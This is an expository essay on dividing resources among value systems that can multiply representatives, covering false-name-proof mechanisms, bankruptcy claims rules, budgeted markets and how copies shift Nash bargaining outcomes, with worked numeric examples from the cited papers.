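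But collecting once protects only against invented names. The colleagues in the computer example could turn up in person, collect their slots and hand them over. Copies with agent-neutral values wouldn't need to hand anything over. If Hana wants the cake used for some cause and makes a copy that shares her aim, the two of them and Ivo get a third each. Hana has collected only once, yet two thirds of the cake goes to her cause. She judges the outcome by the sum of her piece and the copy's, but weak false-name-proofness limits only the larger of the two.

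The weaker condition therefore stops a self-regarding claimant from using invented accounts, but it does nothing about value systems that can multiply their supporters.

### A race with names that cost something

Mazorra and Della Penna apply the halving argument to a simpler problem, in which players share a reward R that all of them value equally. If n names appear, the divider distributes a total of r(n), so each name receives r(n)/n. A second name is unprofitable only if r(n)/n is at least twice r(n + 1)/(n + 1), and the largest total that satisfies this for every n is R × n/2^(n−1). If the reward is a single object, the divider can give each name a 1/2^(n−1) chance of winning it and otherwise give it to nobody.

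They compare this with what happens if the divider always pays out the whole reward in equal shares and players pay a cost c for each name. A player with x names who faces y others earns

R × x/(x + y) − c × x.

In Mazorra and Della Penna's example, a reward of 10 is split equally among all names, each name costs 0.1, and the other players have three names between them. A player earns 2.5 − 0.1 = 2.4 with one name and 4 − 0.2 = 3.8 with two. The player does best with fourteen names, earning about 6.8.

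The others can add names too. If each of n players responds as well as possible to the rest, each enters about (n − 1)/n² × R/c names. When this is not a whole number, the players choose at random between the two nearest whole numbers. With four players, this is about nineteen names each, or 75 in all. The names cost a total of 7.5, leaving 2.5 of the original 10. Each player ends up with about 0.6, compared with 2.4 if everyone had entered once.

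In general, the players spend all but R/n of the reward on names. This total does not depend on the cost of a name, because players enter more names when each costs less. If the cost fell from 0.1 to 0.001, each of the four players would enter 1,875 names and they would still spend 7.5 in total. Making copies cheaper would not reduce the waste, at least while copies cost every side the same. If one side could copy more cheaply than the rest, it would win a larger share.

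With seven or more players, this race wastes less of the reward than the false-name-proof rule that prevents it. With two players, the rule distributes the whole reward, while a race leaves half. With six, the rule distributes about 19 percent and a race leaves about 17 percent. With seven, those shares are 11 percent and 14 percent. With twenty, a race leaves 5 percent, over a thousand times what the rule would distribute.

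A higher cost per name could stop the race, but it would have to be high relative to a player's share. Suppose n players have one name each. A second name raises a player's income from R/n to 2R/(n + 1), so it is unprofitable only if it costs at least R(n − 1)/(n(n + 1)). For four players sharing 10, this threshold is 1.5, compared with an equal share of 2.5. As the number of players grows, the threshold approaches a full equal share.

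If the first name costs as much as the others, four players would spend 6 of the 10 just to take part, which is still less than the 7.5 they would spend in a race. Making the first name free would avoid this loss, but the divider would then need to know which names are first names.

Having many participants doesn't solve the problem either. Nag (2025), in *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges*, studies a market for indivisible goods in which each name has less influence on prices as the market grows, so lying under a single name gains almost nothing. Nag proves that lying also becomes almost pointless for the parties behind the names only if every party's share of the names shrinks towards zero. A value system with a tenth of all representatives could still gain by coordinating their reports, however large the market became. Fairness between names also doesn't guarantee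 fairness between the parties behind them. Nag derives a minimum cost per name that would deter extra names in a large market.

So far, each party has controlled all its names. Mazorra and Della Penna also consider players who can commit their extra identities to act independently, for example by delegating to an AI system. Suppose players compete for a reward R by spending money, and the divider shares R in proportion to their spending. A player gains nothing by splitting its spending between two names it controls, because the total is unchanged. With n independent players, each ends up with a net gain of R/n², so three players each gain a ninth of the reward.

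If one of the three players splits into two independent players, and the others know it, each of the four gains a sixteenth. The pair together gains an eighth, which is more than the ninth that the original player would gain without splitting. The split helps the pair because the other two players face more competition and respond by spending less. A copy that shares its original's values but makes its own decisions could have the same effect. So a rule can remove any advantage from extra names that one party controls and still reward that party for creating independent allies.

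### Ways around the limit

The halving argument assumes that the rule treats names alike, that the divider doesn't know how many parties there are or who controls which name, that names are free and that nobody pays for a share. Relaxing any of these assumptions can reduce the waste.

The first-come rule treats names unequally. If value systems always want more, it would give the entire universe to whichever one registered first. They would then compete to register first rather than to register more names.

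If the divider knows that there are exactly n parties, nothing has to be wasted. Mazorra Roig gives a rule that pays each name R/n if exactly n names appear and pays nothing otherwise. A party that entered an extra name would lose its whole share. Every other party would too, so the rule offers no protection against a saboteur or an honest mistake in the count. If the divider knows only how likely each number of parties is, the best rule can still generally pay out more than the halving rule, provided each party expects the others to enter once.

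Mazorra and Della Penna show that it can also be enough for the players, rather than the divider, to know how many players there are. In their scheme, each player stakes money, and the divider shares out a pot in proportion to the stakes. The pot grows with the total stake up to a target, then shrinks steeply. Splitting a stake among several names has no effect because only the amounts count. If all n players can afford it, each stakes about 1/n of the target, and together they receive nearly the whole reward in equal shares. But players who are unsure of n don't know how much to stake, and if their total exceeds the target, the pot may vanish.

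Another way to resolve this conflict is to use evidence about who controls which name. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, consider how to pay people who supply training data for machine learning. Suppose two suppliers' data are worthless apart and worth 1 together. The Shapley value, a standard rule that pays people according to their average contribution, gives each supplier a half. If one supplier splits its data between two accounts and all three parts are needed, each account gets a third, so that supplier's total rises to two thirds, as Hana's share did.

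Burnat and Davidson propose to group data that appear to have a common origin and pay each group as one supplier. In tests with copied and nearly copied data, cheats earned 1.74 times the honest payment under the ordinary Shapley value. Grouping reduced this to 0.96 times, which made cheating unprofitable. But detecting a supplier who divides a dataset into dissimilar parts requires other evidence, such as links between accounts. Value systems add another difficulty, because representatives may share values without sharing an origin.

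A weaker standard allows extra names as long as they do not make people worse off overall. *On the optimality of Shapley mechanism for funding public excludable goods* (2023) proposes this standard for groups that share the cost of something all of them can use, such as a private road. The rule in that paper divides the cost equally among the members, drops anyone who would rather not pay, and repeats this until everyone left accepts their share.

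False names can even help everybody in such a group. In an example based on one from Mazorra and Della Penna, a road costs 1. It is worth 1.1 to one person and 0.3 to each of two others. An equal share is a third, which is more than the road is worth to the two others, so they drop out and the first person pays the full cost. If the first person enters under two names, an equal share falls to a quarter and everybody stays. The first person then pays a half, and the others each pay 0.25 for a road worth 0.3 to them. This depends on the road remaining available to everybody when one person uses it. A star that one value system uses up is no longer available to its rivals.

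Payments can eliminate waste, but the highest bidder again takes everything. In *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms*, Pan, Mazorra and colleagues (2024) consider a single good, which may be divisible, and bidders who value it in proportion to the amount they get. They require a rule that treats names alike, hands out the whole good, makes honesty the best strategy, gives no advantage to false names and charges nothing to people who don't value the good. They prove that only the second-price auction meets all these conditions, with the highest bidders sharing the good or drawing lots if they tie.

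To see why lower bidders get nothing, suppose one bidder values the good at 10, many others value it at 6, and the rule gives the lower bidders a combined 20 percent chance of winning, however many there are. The high bidder can add a false name that bids 6. If this brings the number of low bids to n, the false name wins with probability 0.2/n and pays at most 6, so the high bidder gains at least 0.8/n on average. To cancel that gain, the rule must leave the high bidder at least 0.8/n worse off whenever an nth low bid arrives. These losses would add up without limit, because the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... does, but the high bidder can't lose more than 10 in total. The lower bidders' combined chance must therefore shrink towards zero as their number grows. Pan and colleagues extend the result to smaller numbers of bidders.

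They find slightly more room if false names only have to be unprofitable on average, when everyone else is honest and uses one name. Their example is a lottery with a ticket price that rises with the number of names. If at least two bidders are willing to pay the price, they draw lots and the winner pays it. Otherwise the highest bidder gets the good and pays the second-highest bid. When valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the ticket price for ten names is 0.9. In large groups the lottery takes place only about a quarter of the time, and only bidders with very high valuations can enter.

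Pan and colleagues leave open whether a rule that sometimes favours lower bidders could keep its waste below some fixed limit. They also ask which rules would become possible if each false name had a small cost.

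## Which rules give the same total when a claimant splits or merges?

So far, a party that adds a name has gained a second claimant with the same rights as the first. The problem is much easier if each party starts with a claim of a definite size and must split that claim among its names. A rule can then distribute everything, charge nobody and ensure that nobody gains by adding names. But only the proportional rule does this, and it gives nothing to anyone without a claim.

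### Claims that exceed the total

In a claims problem, a divider shares out an amount E among claimants whose claims add up to more than E. The standard example is a bankrupt firm that owes its creditors more than it is worth. Barry O'Neill set out the formal model in 1982. Each claimant i has a claim cᵢ, and C is the sum of all the claims.

O'Neill also proposed the requirement now called merging-splitting-proofness. A rule meets it if a group's total award stays the same when its members pool their claims in one claimant or spread them over several. False-name-proofness concerns parties that can add names without giving anything up, whereas here a party with two names must divide one claim between them. Merging-splitting-proofness also covers several parties that pose as one. It assumes the claims are known, so it doesn't protect against lies about their size.

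*Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations* (Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai, 2005) gives an example with claims of 1, 3 and 3 and an estate of 6. The constrained equal awards rule gives each creditor the same amount, except that no creditor gets more than its claim. The creditors receive 1, 2.5 and 2.5, so the first two get a total of 3.5. If the second creditor transfers one unit of its claim to the first before the division, the claims become 2, 2 and 3, and each creditor receives 2. The first two now get a total of 4 and can share the gain.

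The proportional rule gives each claimant (cᵢ/C) × E. The first two creditors receive 6/7 and 18/7, a total of about 3.43. After the transfer they receive 12/7 each, which adds up to the same total.

A third rule, constrained equal losses, gives everyone the same loss, except that nobody loses more than their claim. The next table shows what happens under each rule if the second creditor splits its claim in half or pools it with the third creditor's.

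| Rule | Second creditor, one claim of 3 | Second creditor, two claims of 1.5 | Second and third, separate | Second and third, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal awards | 2.5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Proportional | 2.57 | 2.57 | 5.14 | 5.14 |
| Equal losses | 2.67 | 2.5 | 5.33 | 5.5 |

Equal awards reward splitting because each name gets its own equal portion. Equal losses reward merging because a merged claimant bears only one loss.

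### Why the rule must be proportional

Ju and colleagues show that no other rule works, as long as there are at least three potential claimants. According to their Theorem 8, a rule is merging-splitting-proof exactly when awards are additive in claims. If E and C are fixed and w(x) is the award for a claim of size x, this means that

w(x + y) = w(x) + w(y).

If all claimants but one pool their claims, their combined award must stay the same. If the awards always add up to E, the remaining claimant's award must also stay the same, so it cannot depend on how the other claims are divided up. It also cannot depend on the claimant's name, or a claimant could gain by moving its claim to a name that receives more. With E and the total of all claims fixed, let w(x) be the award for a claim of x. Two claimants with claims of x and y receive w(x) + w(y) separately, which must equal the w(x + y) they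 receive if they merge.

Theorem 9 also requires that the rule hand out all of E and that no award be negative. A claim of x must then receive (x/C) × E, where C is the total claim. In *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem*, de Frutos (1999) proves this by first dividing C into equal parts. If there are 100 parts, each must receive E/100, so a claimant with 37 of them receives 37 percent of E. The same reasoning covers every claim that is an exact fraction of C. A larger claim never receives less than a smaller one, so the award for any other claim must lie between the awards for fractions just above and below it. Those fractions can be as close to the claim as we like, so the same formula must hold.

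Ju and colleagues need to assume only that two claimants cannot change their total by merging and that one claimant cannot change its total by splitting in two. These assumptions imply the same for larger groups.

They also allow several kinds of claim. If cᵢₖ is claimant i's claim of kind k and Cₖ is the total of that kind, the award must be

E × Σₖ Wₖ × cᵢₖ/Cₖ.

The weights Wₖ are nonnegative and add up to 1. They may depend on E and the totals, but not on who holds what. For example, a divider could give equal weight to wealth and to a fixed list of people. A value system with 20 percent of the wealth and 60 percent of the people on the list would then receive 40 percent of the estate, however many names it used. The weights can also express priorities. If bondholders come before shareholders, all the weight falls on bonds until the estate is large enough to pay them in full.

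### Rules that resist only splitting

If the only worry is that value systems will multiply, perhaps a rule could resist splitting without also resisting merging. Ju (2003), in *Manipulation via merging and splitting in claims problems*, and de Frutos both describe rules that resist one but not the other. De Frutos finds that, among rules meeting some standard conditions, which one a rule resists depends on how fast awards rise with claims. If awards rise more than proportionally, splitting doesn't help but merging can.

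*Bi-Compositional Division Rules* (Schlegel, 2026) describes a continuous family of rules from equal awards through the proportional rule to equal losses. Claimants cannot gain by merging under rules on the equal-awards side, or by splitting under rules on the equal-losses side. Only the proportional rule prevents both kinds of gain. Awards become steadily less equal toward the equal-losses end, so the proportional rule is the most equal rule in the family that prevents gains from splitting. Rules closer to equal losses would give larger claimants even more.

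Under some rules, whether claimants gain by splitting or by merging depends on the size of the estate. The Talmud rule, which reconstructs awards recorded in the Babylonian Talmud, equalises awards when the estate is less than half of the total claims and equalises losses when it is more, with each award or loss capped at half the claim. De Frutos considers claims of 100, 200, 300 and 400. With an estate of 400, the largest claimant gets 125, but 175 if it splits its claim in half. With an estate of 700, the two smallest claimants get about 167 between them, but 200 if they merge.

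### What should the shares be proportional to?

Equal shares per representative fail because each new representative brings a new claim instead of taking part of an old one. Letting each value system claim whatever it wants fails for the same reason, since it could claim the whole universe under every name. The divider needs to give shares in proportion to some quantity, called an entitlement base, that a holder must divide among its parts when it splits.

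Dividing by any such base gives nothing to claimants who have none of it. If the rule gave them something, other claimants could create false names that also have none of it and collect the same amount for each.

*An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2019) shows that dividing a total in proportion to the square root of each holding, which reduces the inequality, rewards splitting. Suppose two parties hold 100 units each. Each holding has a square root of 10, so each party gets half. If one party spreads its holding over a hundred names, with one unit per name, each name has a square root of 1, and that party gets 100/110 of the total, or about 91 percent.

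**Wealth.** Shares in proportion to wealth would favour whoever was rich at the time of the division. A copy has no wealth except what its original gives it, so copying would not immediately raise a value system's share. But copies can work and save, so copying could raise it over time. The divider would also have to subtract debts. Otherwise two allies could lend the same million dollars back and forth, and each loan would add another million to their recorded assets.

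**Computing power.** The digital currency Bitcoin already uses this base. Computers run by participants called miners guess the answer to a puzzle, and the first miner to succeed collects a reward. A miner's chance of winning equals its share of the total computing power. Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden prove that only proportional rewards can treat accounts alike, pay out everything, make splitting unprofitable and prevent groups from merging in a way that benefits every member, all at once.

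The divider can allocate shares by computing power without knowing who anybody is, because each solved puzzle is evidence that somebody did the work. By counting solutions to many easier puzzles, it can estimate each account's computing power fairly accurately. But anyone can increase their share by buying computers, which leads to a spending contest like the one Mazorra and Della Penna analysed, where three equal players together spend two thirds of the prize. Dividing by computing power would also favour value systems that own chip factories and leave people without computers with nothing.

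Bitcoin pays rewards by lottery, and a small miner might wait decades to win, so miners who dislike risk join pools and share the proceeds. Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden prove that when miners are risk-averse, no lottery rule that treats accounts alike can resist both splitting and merging. Dividing each reward in proportion to computing power solves this problem. A divider who wanted value systems to stay separate should therefore divide the galaxies among them instead of holding a lottery for all of the galaxies.

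The divider could use a head count from a past date, giving one unit to every person alive then and making all shares proportional to units. Anybody who made a copy afterwards would have to split a unit with it, so nobody could gain units by multiplying. Bostrom and Shulman's suggestion of spreading 10 percent of resources among humanity as it now exists could work this way.

This base favours value systems that had many supporters on the chosen date. Supporters of later causes would have to persuade people who hold units or buy units from them. Later generations and new digital minds would have nothing unless somebody gave them a share. The date must also fall before people learn of the rule, or they will multiply in advance. The remaining risk is fraud in the records, such as invented births or dead people still on the register.

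### Inflated claims

Under the proportional rule, a claimant gains nothing by splitting a claim among several names but can gain by exaggerating it. Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne (2026), in *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*, point out that under every standard rule a larger claim never gets less and may get more. They report an earlier result for claimants who can state any claim up to a common limit at no cost. In equilibrium, each claimant gets an equal share, or the limit if that is smaller, under any of the standard rules. Proportional division then gives every name the same amount, so extra names are profitable again.

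Zumer and colleagues instead assume that claims cost something to support. Proving a true claim takes evidence and lawyers, and a false claim also brings penalties. A rule makes honesty the best choice if claiming one more true unit always brings in at least what it costs to prove, and claiming one more false unit never brings in more than it costs.

Under the proportional rule, the gain from claiming an extra unit varies widely. Suppose the estate is 100 and a claimant has an honest claim of 10. Exaggerating by one unit raises the award by about 0.82 if the others claim 100 in total, but by only 0.11 if they claim 900. Across all possible cases, the gain ranges from almost nothing to almost a full unit. Zumer and colleagues conclude that the proportional rule ensures honesty only if true claims cost nothing to prove and false ones cost at least their full amount. A dated head count with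 reliable records might come close to meeting these conditions. Wealth would be harder because valuing a company or an art collection is expensive.

They identify another rule, related to the Talmud rule, that ensures honesty over the widest possible range of costs. With N claimants, it works when proving a true unit costs at most 1/N and proving a false unit costs at least 1 − 1/N. But this rule rewards merging. If the estate is 1 and the claims are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, it awards 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. If the two smaller claimants merged, their total would rise from 1/3 to 1/2.

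### Budgets for parties that want different things

The proportional rule treats all units of the resource as alike. If one value system wants nearby galaxies and another cares only about size, giving each a slice of everything would be wasteful. A market with budgets lets each buy what it values most. The divider gives each claimant artificial money and finds prices at which the claimants together want exactly what is available. The money is worthless afterwards, so every claimant spends all of it.

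Economists call this a Fisher market. In the simplest version, the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its parts, and each buyer spends its budget on whatever gives it the most value per unit of money. Kroer, Peysakhovich and colleagues (2019), in *Computing large market equilibria using abstractions*, explain that the resulting division can be found by maximising

Σᵢ Bᵢ × log uᵢ,

where Bᵢ is a buyer's budget and uᵢ is the value of its bundle. The result is Pareto efficient and, if all budgets are equal, envy-free. The Wharton business school uses a related method to allocate places in courses. *Infinite-Dimensional Fisher Markets and Tractable Fair Division* (2020) extends the model to a continuous range of goods, such as the points of a cake.

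Suppose a buyer splits its budget equally between two copies that both report its true valuation. At the old prices, each copy wants half of the original's bundle, so total demand is unchanged and those prices still clear the market. *Proportional Dynamics in Linear Fisher Markets with Auto-bidding* (2024) notes that the equilibrium prices and the value each buyer obtains are unique, so no other equilibrium could make the copies better off. But if every name received an equal budget, the second copy would bring new money and the buyer would gain. Budgets therefore must be based on something like wealth or a dated head count.

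A claimant can still gain by reporting false valuations. Suppose Kira and Leo have a budget of 1 each. Kira values a near region and a far region equally, while Leo wants only the near one. If both are honest, each region costs 1, Leo buys the near one, and Kira buys the far one, which is worth half of the total to her. If Kira claims that three quarters of the value lies in the near region, the near region's price rises to 1.5 and the far region's falls to 0.5. Leo can then afford only two thirds of the near region. Kira gets the other third and the whole far region, worth two thirds of the total to her.

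She could do the same with two names, reporting value only for the near region under one and only for the far region under the other. But extra names add almost nothing to what she can achieve by lying under one. She could instead use a single name with the same total budget and report valuations proportional to the prices her two names would face. Under those valuations, every bundle that uses the whole budget is equally good, including the one her two names would get between them, so the same prices would still balance supply and demand. The only difference is that the outcome may depend on how the divider breaks ties.

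Treating copies with slightly different values as one claimant causes only slight envy. To make large markets easier to compute, Kroer and colleagues replace each group of similar buyers with one representative buyer, then divide its purchases among the group. They show that the resulting envy is no greater than the difference between a buyer's true valuation and the one used in its place. Exact copies have no such difference, so the divider could treat them as one buyer with their combined budget.

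These results depend on a constant price per unit. *Counteracting Inequality in Markets via Convex Pricing* (2020) considers unit prices that rise with the amount a buyer takes, which would limit what the rich could buy. If the cost of a purchase is the square of its size, a buyer pays 100 for ten units under one name, but only 10 in total by buying one unit under each of ten names. As with square roots, a rule that favours small holders also rewards large holders for splitting into several names.

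In other cases, a project needs several resources at once. Acosta-Vega, Algaba and Sánchez-Soriano (2022), in *On proportionality in multi-issue problems with crossed claims*, propose giving all claimants the same fraction of their claims and raising that fraction until some resource runs out. Claimants who need that resource then receive no more, while the fraction keeps rising for the others.

Suppose there are 60 units of energy and 100 of metal. One claimant wants 60 units of both, another wants 60 of energy, and a third wants 90 of metal. When each has received half of their claim, the awards are 30 of both, 30 of energy and 45 of metal, and the energy is gone. The third claimant takes the remaining 25 units of metal and ends with 70. Under this rule, splitting a claim never changes its holder's total, and merging claimants who want the same resources never changes their combined total.

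### Adding a minimum for everyone

Because proportional division can leave some claimants with almost nothing, many proposals add a minimum per head. In *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems*, Bandyopadhyay, Ertemel and colleagues (2026) study a rule that first gives everybody a fixed amount L, or their full claim if it is smaller. It then divides the rest in proportion to the unmet parts of the claims. If there isn't enough to give everybody this minimum, the rule lowers L until there is.

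In their example, the estate is 100, the claims are 50 and 100, and L is 25. Each claimant first receives 25, which leaves unpaid claims of 25 and 75. The remaining 50 is split in proportion to those claims, into 12.5 and 37.5, so the final awards are 37.5 and 62.5. The larger claimant can get much more by dividing its claim.

| How the larger claimant enters | Its total award | Award to the other claimant |
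|---|---|---|
| One claim of 100 | 62.5 | 37.5 |
| Two claims of 50 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Four claims of 25 | 80 | 20 |
| Ten claims of 10 | 90.9 | 9.1 |

With four claims of 25, there are five names, and a minimum of 25 for each would add up to 125. The rule can give each name only 20, so it divides the total equally among them. With ten claims, the smaller claimant gets far less than the 25 that the minimum was meant to guarantee. Without the minimum, it would have got 33.3 in every row.

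Bandyopadhyay and colleagues prove that their rule resists manipulation in which existing claimants move claims among themselves and all stay at or above L, but the proof does not cover new names. Their paper compares the rule to the English Premier League, which shares part of its broadcasting revenue equally among clubs and part according to results. That arrangement is safe as long as a club cannot enter the league twice.

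Setting aside a fixed part of the estate for equal division would at least limit the gain from adding names. Ju and colleagues show that, when the list of claimants is fixed, nobody gains from transferring claims under a rule that divides part of the estate equally and the rest proportionally. Suppose the equal part is 10 percent, and two value systems each have half the base and one name. If one of them grows to 99 names, it gets 99 percent of the equal part, and its total rises from 50 to 54.9 percent. Its total stays below 55 percent however many names it adds. There would be no such limit if each name were promised a fixed amount.

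The equal part becomes completely safe from splitting and merging if the divider shares it according to a head count taken on a fixed date. A place in that count is then a second kind of claim, which a holder must divide among its copies, and the whole rule is a weighted average of proportional rules.

### When the awards are indivisible

All of this assumes that the divider can award any fraction. Ju and colleagues note that if awards must be whole numbers, no rule can meet all their conditions. Parliaments also have to award whole numbers when they give parties seats in proportion to votes. Thomas Jefferson's method divides every party's votes by a common number and rounds down, while John Quincy Adams's rounds up, and each adjusts the common number until the seats add up correctly. Michel Balinski and Peyton Young showed in *Fair Representation* (1982) that, among methods of this type,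 only Jefferson's ensures that parties never lose seats by merging, and so never gain them by splitting. Only Adams's ensures that parties never lose seats by splitting, and so never gain them by merging. Suppose two value systems with 54 and 46 units of an entitlement base are dividing ten galaxies. Both methods give them five each. If the larger system splits into nine names with six units each, Adams's method gives every name one galaxy, so the system gets nine of the ten. Jefferson's method gives it three. Adams's method is vulnerable because it rounds even the smallest claim up to one galaxy, which amounts to a minimum per name.

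## Do extra representatives also help in bargaining?

All the rules so far need a divider who can impose them. Rival value systems might instead negotiate, with no division until everyone agrees. In the standard theory of bargaining, a side with more representatives still gets more, even though a deal has to satisfy both sides however many people each one sends. Its share is the same as under an equal split per head.

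### The Nash solution

In a bargaining problem, the parties can choose among several agreements, and each party has a fallback, which is what it gets if they fail to agree. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution that picks the agreement with the largest product of gains,

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × ... × (uₙ − dₙ),

where uᵢ is the value of the agreement to bargainer i and dᵢ is the value of its fallback.

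Suppose Maya and Noah are splitting a pie of size 1, each values a piece by its size, and neither gets anything without a deal. If Maya's share is x, the product of their gains is x × (1 − x), which is largest when x is a half. If Maya could secure 0.4 without a deal, the product would be (x − 0.4) × (1 − x), and she would get 0.7, which is her fallback plus half of the remaining 0.6.

*Bargaining via Weber’s law* (2024) lists the four conditions from which Nash derived the solution. It must be impossible to make one party better off without hurting another. The result must not depend on the scale on which a party measures value. Removing agreements that the parties would not have chosen must not change the result. Finally, bargainers in identical positions must get the same, a condition called symmetry.

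Without symmetry, the other conditions also allow weighted Nash solutions, which raise each gain to a positive weight wᵢ before multiplying. The weights add up to 1. If Maya has a weight of 0.6 and no fallback, the solution maximises x^0.6 × (1 − x)^0.4, and she gets 0.6 of the pie.

### Copies turn into weights

*Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining* (Kalai, 1977) shows that these weights can stand for numbers of representatives. Replicating each party some number of times and applying the symmetric solution produces exactly the two-party solutions that meet every condition except symmetry.

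To see how this works, put p copies of Maya and q copies of Noah at the table, and let each copy value every agreement just as its original does. The gain x now appears p times in the product and the gain 1 − x appears q times, so the solution maximises

x^p × (1 − x)^q.

The logarithm of this product is p log x + q log(1 − x), which peaks where p/x = q/(1 − x). Maya's side therefore gets p/(p + q) of the pie, and Noah's gets q/(p + q). Ninety representatives against ten get 90 percent, the same as under an equal split per head.

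These copies have agent-neutral values, since each is content with whatever its side receives as a whole. If the copies are self-regarding, each wants its own share, and the hundred bargainers get 1 percent each. Maya's ninety copies again hold 90 percent between them, but the original Maya now has only 1 percent.

### The joint-bargaining paradox

The economist John Harsanyi noticed the same arithmetic in mergers. Three bargainers who split a pie equally get a third each. If two merge and bargain as one, the pie is split between two bargainers, so the merged pair gets half, down from two thirds. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, traces the observation to Harsanyi's 1977 book. The result seems paradoxical because people usually expect unions and cartels to gain strength by bargaining together.

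The gain from splitting is the same result in reverse. A bargainer who faces one rival gets half, but if it splits into two bargainers, they get two thirds between them.

Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga, in *Bargaining and membership*, calculate what members gain by leaving a group. Suppose two groups of three people must all agree before anybody gets anything, and they split the pie equally between the groups and then equally within each. Everyone gets a sixth. If one person leaves to bargain alone, there are three parties, so the leaver gets a third and the two former partners still get a sixth each. The original three now have two thirds between them. If a second person leaves, there are four parties, so each of the three gets a quarter, for a total of three quarters. The second departure reduces the first leaver's share from a third to a quarter, but it raises the second leaver's from a sixth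 to a quarter, so self-interested members keep leaving. A group with agent-neutral values would welcome every departure, because its total rises each time.

Trade unions face a similar choice. *The Structure of Firm-Specific Labour Unions* (Upmann and Müller, 2013) uses the weighted Nash solution to compare one joint union with separate unions for two kinds of worker. It finds that at least one kind gains by resisting the merger.

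The paradox arises in pure bargaining, where nobody gains anything unless everyone agrees. Chae and Heidhues show in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox* that merging can help bargainers in other situations. In *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, they show that cable operators in separate markets may gain bargaining power against broadcasters by merging.

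Splitting can also leave a party worse off if its fallback depends on acting as one. *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) extends the Nash solution to groups whose members can secure something together. It subtracts only individual fallbacks from the gains, and treats what a group could secure as a minimum that the agreement must give it. Suppose Maya is dividing a total of 1 with one other party, and without an agreement she could secure 0.4 and the other party nothing. Under one name, she would get 0.7, which is her 0.4 plus half of the remaining 0.6. Now suppose she sends two delegates who each bargain for their own share and then hand it over to her, and who could secure the 0.4 only together. Neither has a fallback of its own, so the three bargainers get a third each. Maya ends up with two thirds, which is above the minimum of 0.4 but less than 0.7.

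### Does a copy bring a new veto?

The usual reason for counting bargainers separately, that each can refuse a deal, fails for copies with a common aim and a common fallback. Maya, whose fallback is 0.4, refuses any deal that gives her side less. A copy with agent-neutral values refuses exactly the same deals, so Noah has nobody new to satisfy. But adding the copy means that the symmetric Nash solution now maximises (x − 0.4)² × (1 − x), which gives Maya's side 0.8 instead of 0.7. Her side's share rises only because symmetry treats each name as a separate bargainer.

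Chae and Heidhues explain the joint-bargaining paradox by the "rights to talk" that a group gives up when it merges into a single bargainer. Vidal-Puga interprets these rights as chances to make a proposal. If so, an extra representative could help its side even without adding a veto, but only if each named negotiator gets a turn to propose.

Suppose that in each round a name drawn at random proposes a split, and that each rejection destroys 1 percent of the pie. The side that responds accepts anything at least as good as what it expects from continuing. Let P be the chance that one of Maya's names makes the proposal, and v her side's average share. Then

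v = P × (1 − 0.99 × (1 − v)) + (1 − P) × 0.99 × v.

The first term covers rounds in which Maya's side proposes and concedes just enough for Noah's side to accept. The second covers rounds in which Noah's side does the same. The only solution is v = P, so with ninety of the hundred names, Maya's side makes nine in ten proposals and gets 90 percent on average.

A small change in procedure removes almost all of this advantage. If whoever first rejects a proposal makes the next one, a rejection always passes the turn to the other side, however many names each side has. Extra names can then affect only which side proposes first. That side gets about 50.25 percent, and the other gets about 49.75 percent.

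Imai and Salonen (2000), in *The representative Nash solution for two-sided bargaining problems*, study two groups with exactly opposed preferences, such as rival value systems dividing one resource. Imai, in *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem*, explains that in their model the first person to reject an offer makes the counter-proposal, which essentially reduces the problem to two-person bargaining. When interests within a side coincide, only its toughest member matters, because any offer that satisfies that member satisfies the rest. Exact copies of a representative are equally tough, so adding one doesn't change the outcome.

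A copy that cares about its own share does add a new veto, since it will refuse a deal that gives everything to its original. But that veto protects the copy's share, and the original's share against one rival would drop from a half to a third.

### Delegates who cannot back down

A delegate that hands over all proceeds has no reason of its own to refuse a deal its employer would accept, but a binding contract can give it one. For example, Maya's contract might forbid her delegate to sign any deal that leaves her side less than two thirds. If Noah has no fallback and believes the delegate cannot back down, he is better off accepting a third than getting nothing.

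Maya then gains as much with one delegate as she would from a second name under the symmetric solution. More delegates under the same contract would help only if they made the commitment harder to revoke. Noah can also hire such a delegate, and if both sides insist on two thirds, there is no deal.

Imai describes a subtler contract between two bargainers with diminishing returns, who each value an amount of money by its square root. A third bargainer values every unit equally. The Nash solution gives the third a half and the others a quarter each, because people with diminishing returns settle for less. If the two merged into one bargainer with the same tastes, they would get only a third between them. The contract instead pays one of them in proportion to the square of their joint share. The square cancels the square root, so that person now bargains as if every unit were worth the same.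 When a bargainer drawn at random makes each proposal, the pair's joint share rises to two thirds. Value systems for which twice the resources are always twice as good already bargain this hard, so this contract would not help them.

Groups can also strengthen their bargaining position by making it harder for themselves to agree. *Group bargaining* (Sethi and Yoo, 2024) models two groups that must each ratify a treaty by an internal supermajority. What a group gets in total does not depend on its size, but it rises with the majority the group requires, presumably because more members must find the deal worth supporting. Copies that care only about the group's total would all vote the same way, so the threshold would make no difference for them.

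*The Politics of Bargaining as a Group* considers a group whose members disagree about what to offer and do not know how determined the other side is. All of them favour more aggressive offers than they would make alone, which makes talks more likely to collapse. To reduce that risk, they give up their influence step by step until one member holds all the authority to negotiate.

### Counting groups instead of names

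Vidal-Puga gives each group a chance to propose in proportion to its size, so nobody loses a turn by joining one. This removes the paradox from an example by the economists Krasa, Temimi and Yannelis, in which two people bargain as one against a third. But the rule also rewards adding members who contribute nothing. In one of his examples, two people split a pie equally until one of them teams up with such a person. The pair then gets two thirds of the pie, 7/12 for the original bargainer and 1/12 for the newcomer. Vidal-Puga defends this result with a remark by Sergiu Hart and Mordecai Kurz that someone who has to check with a spouse may get better terms. Under this rule, a value system that can make copies again gains by adding names.

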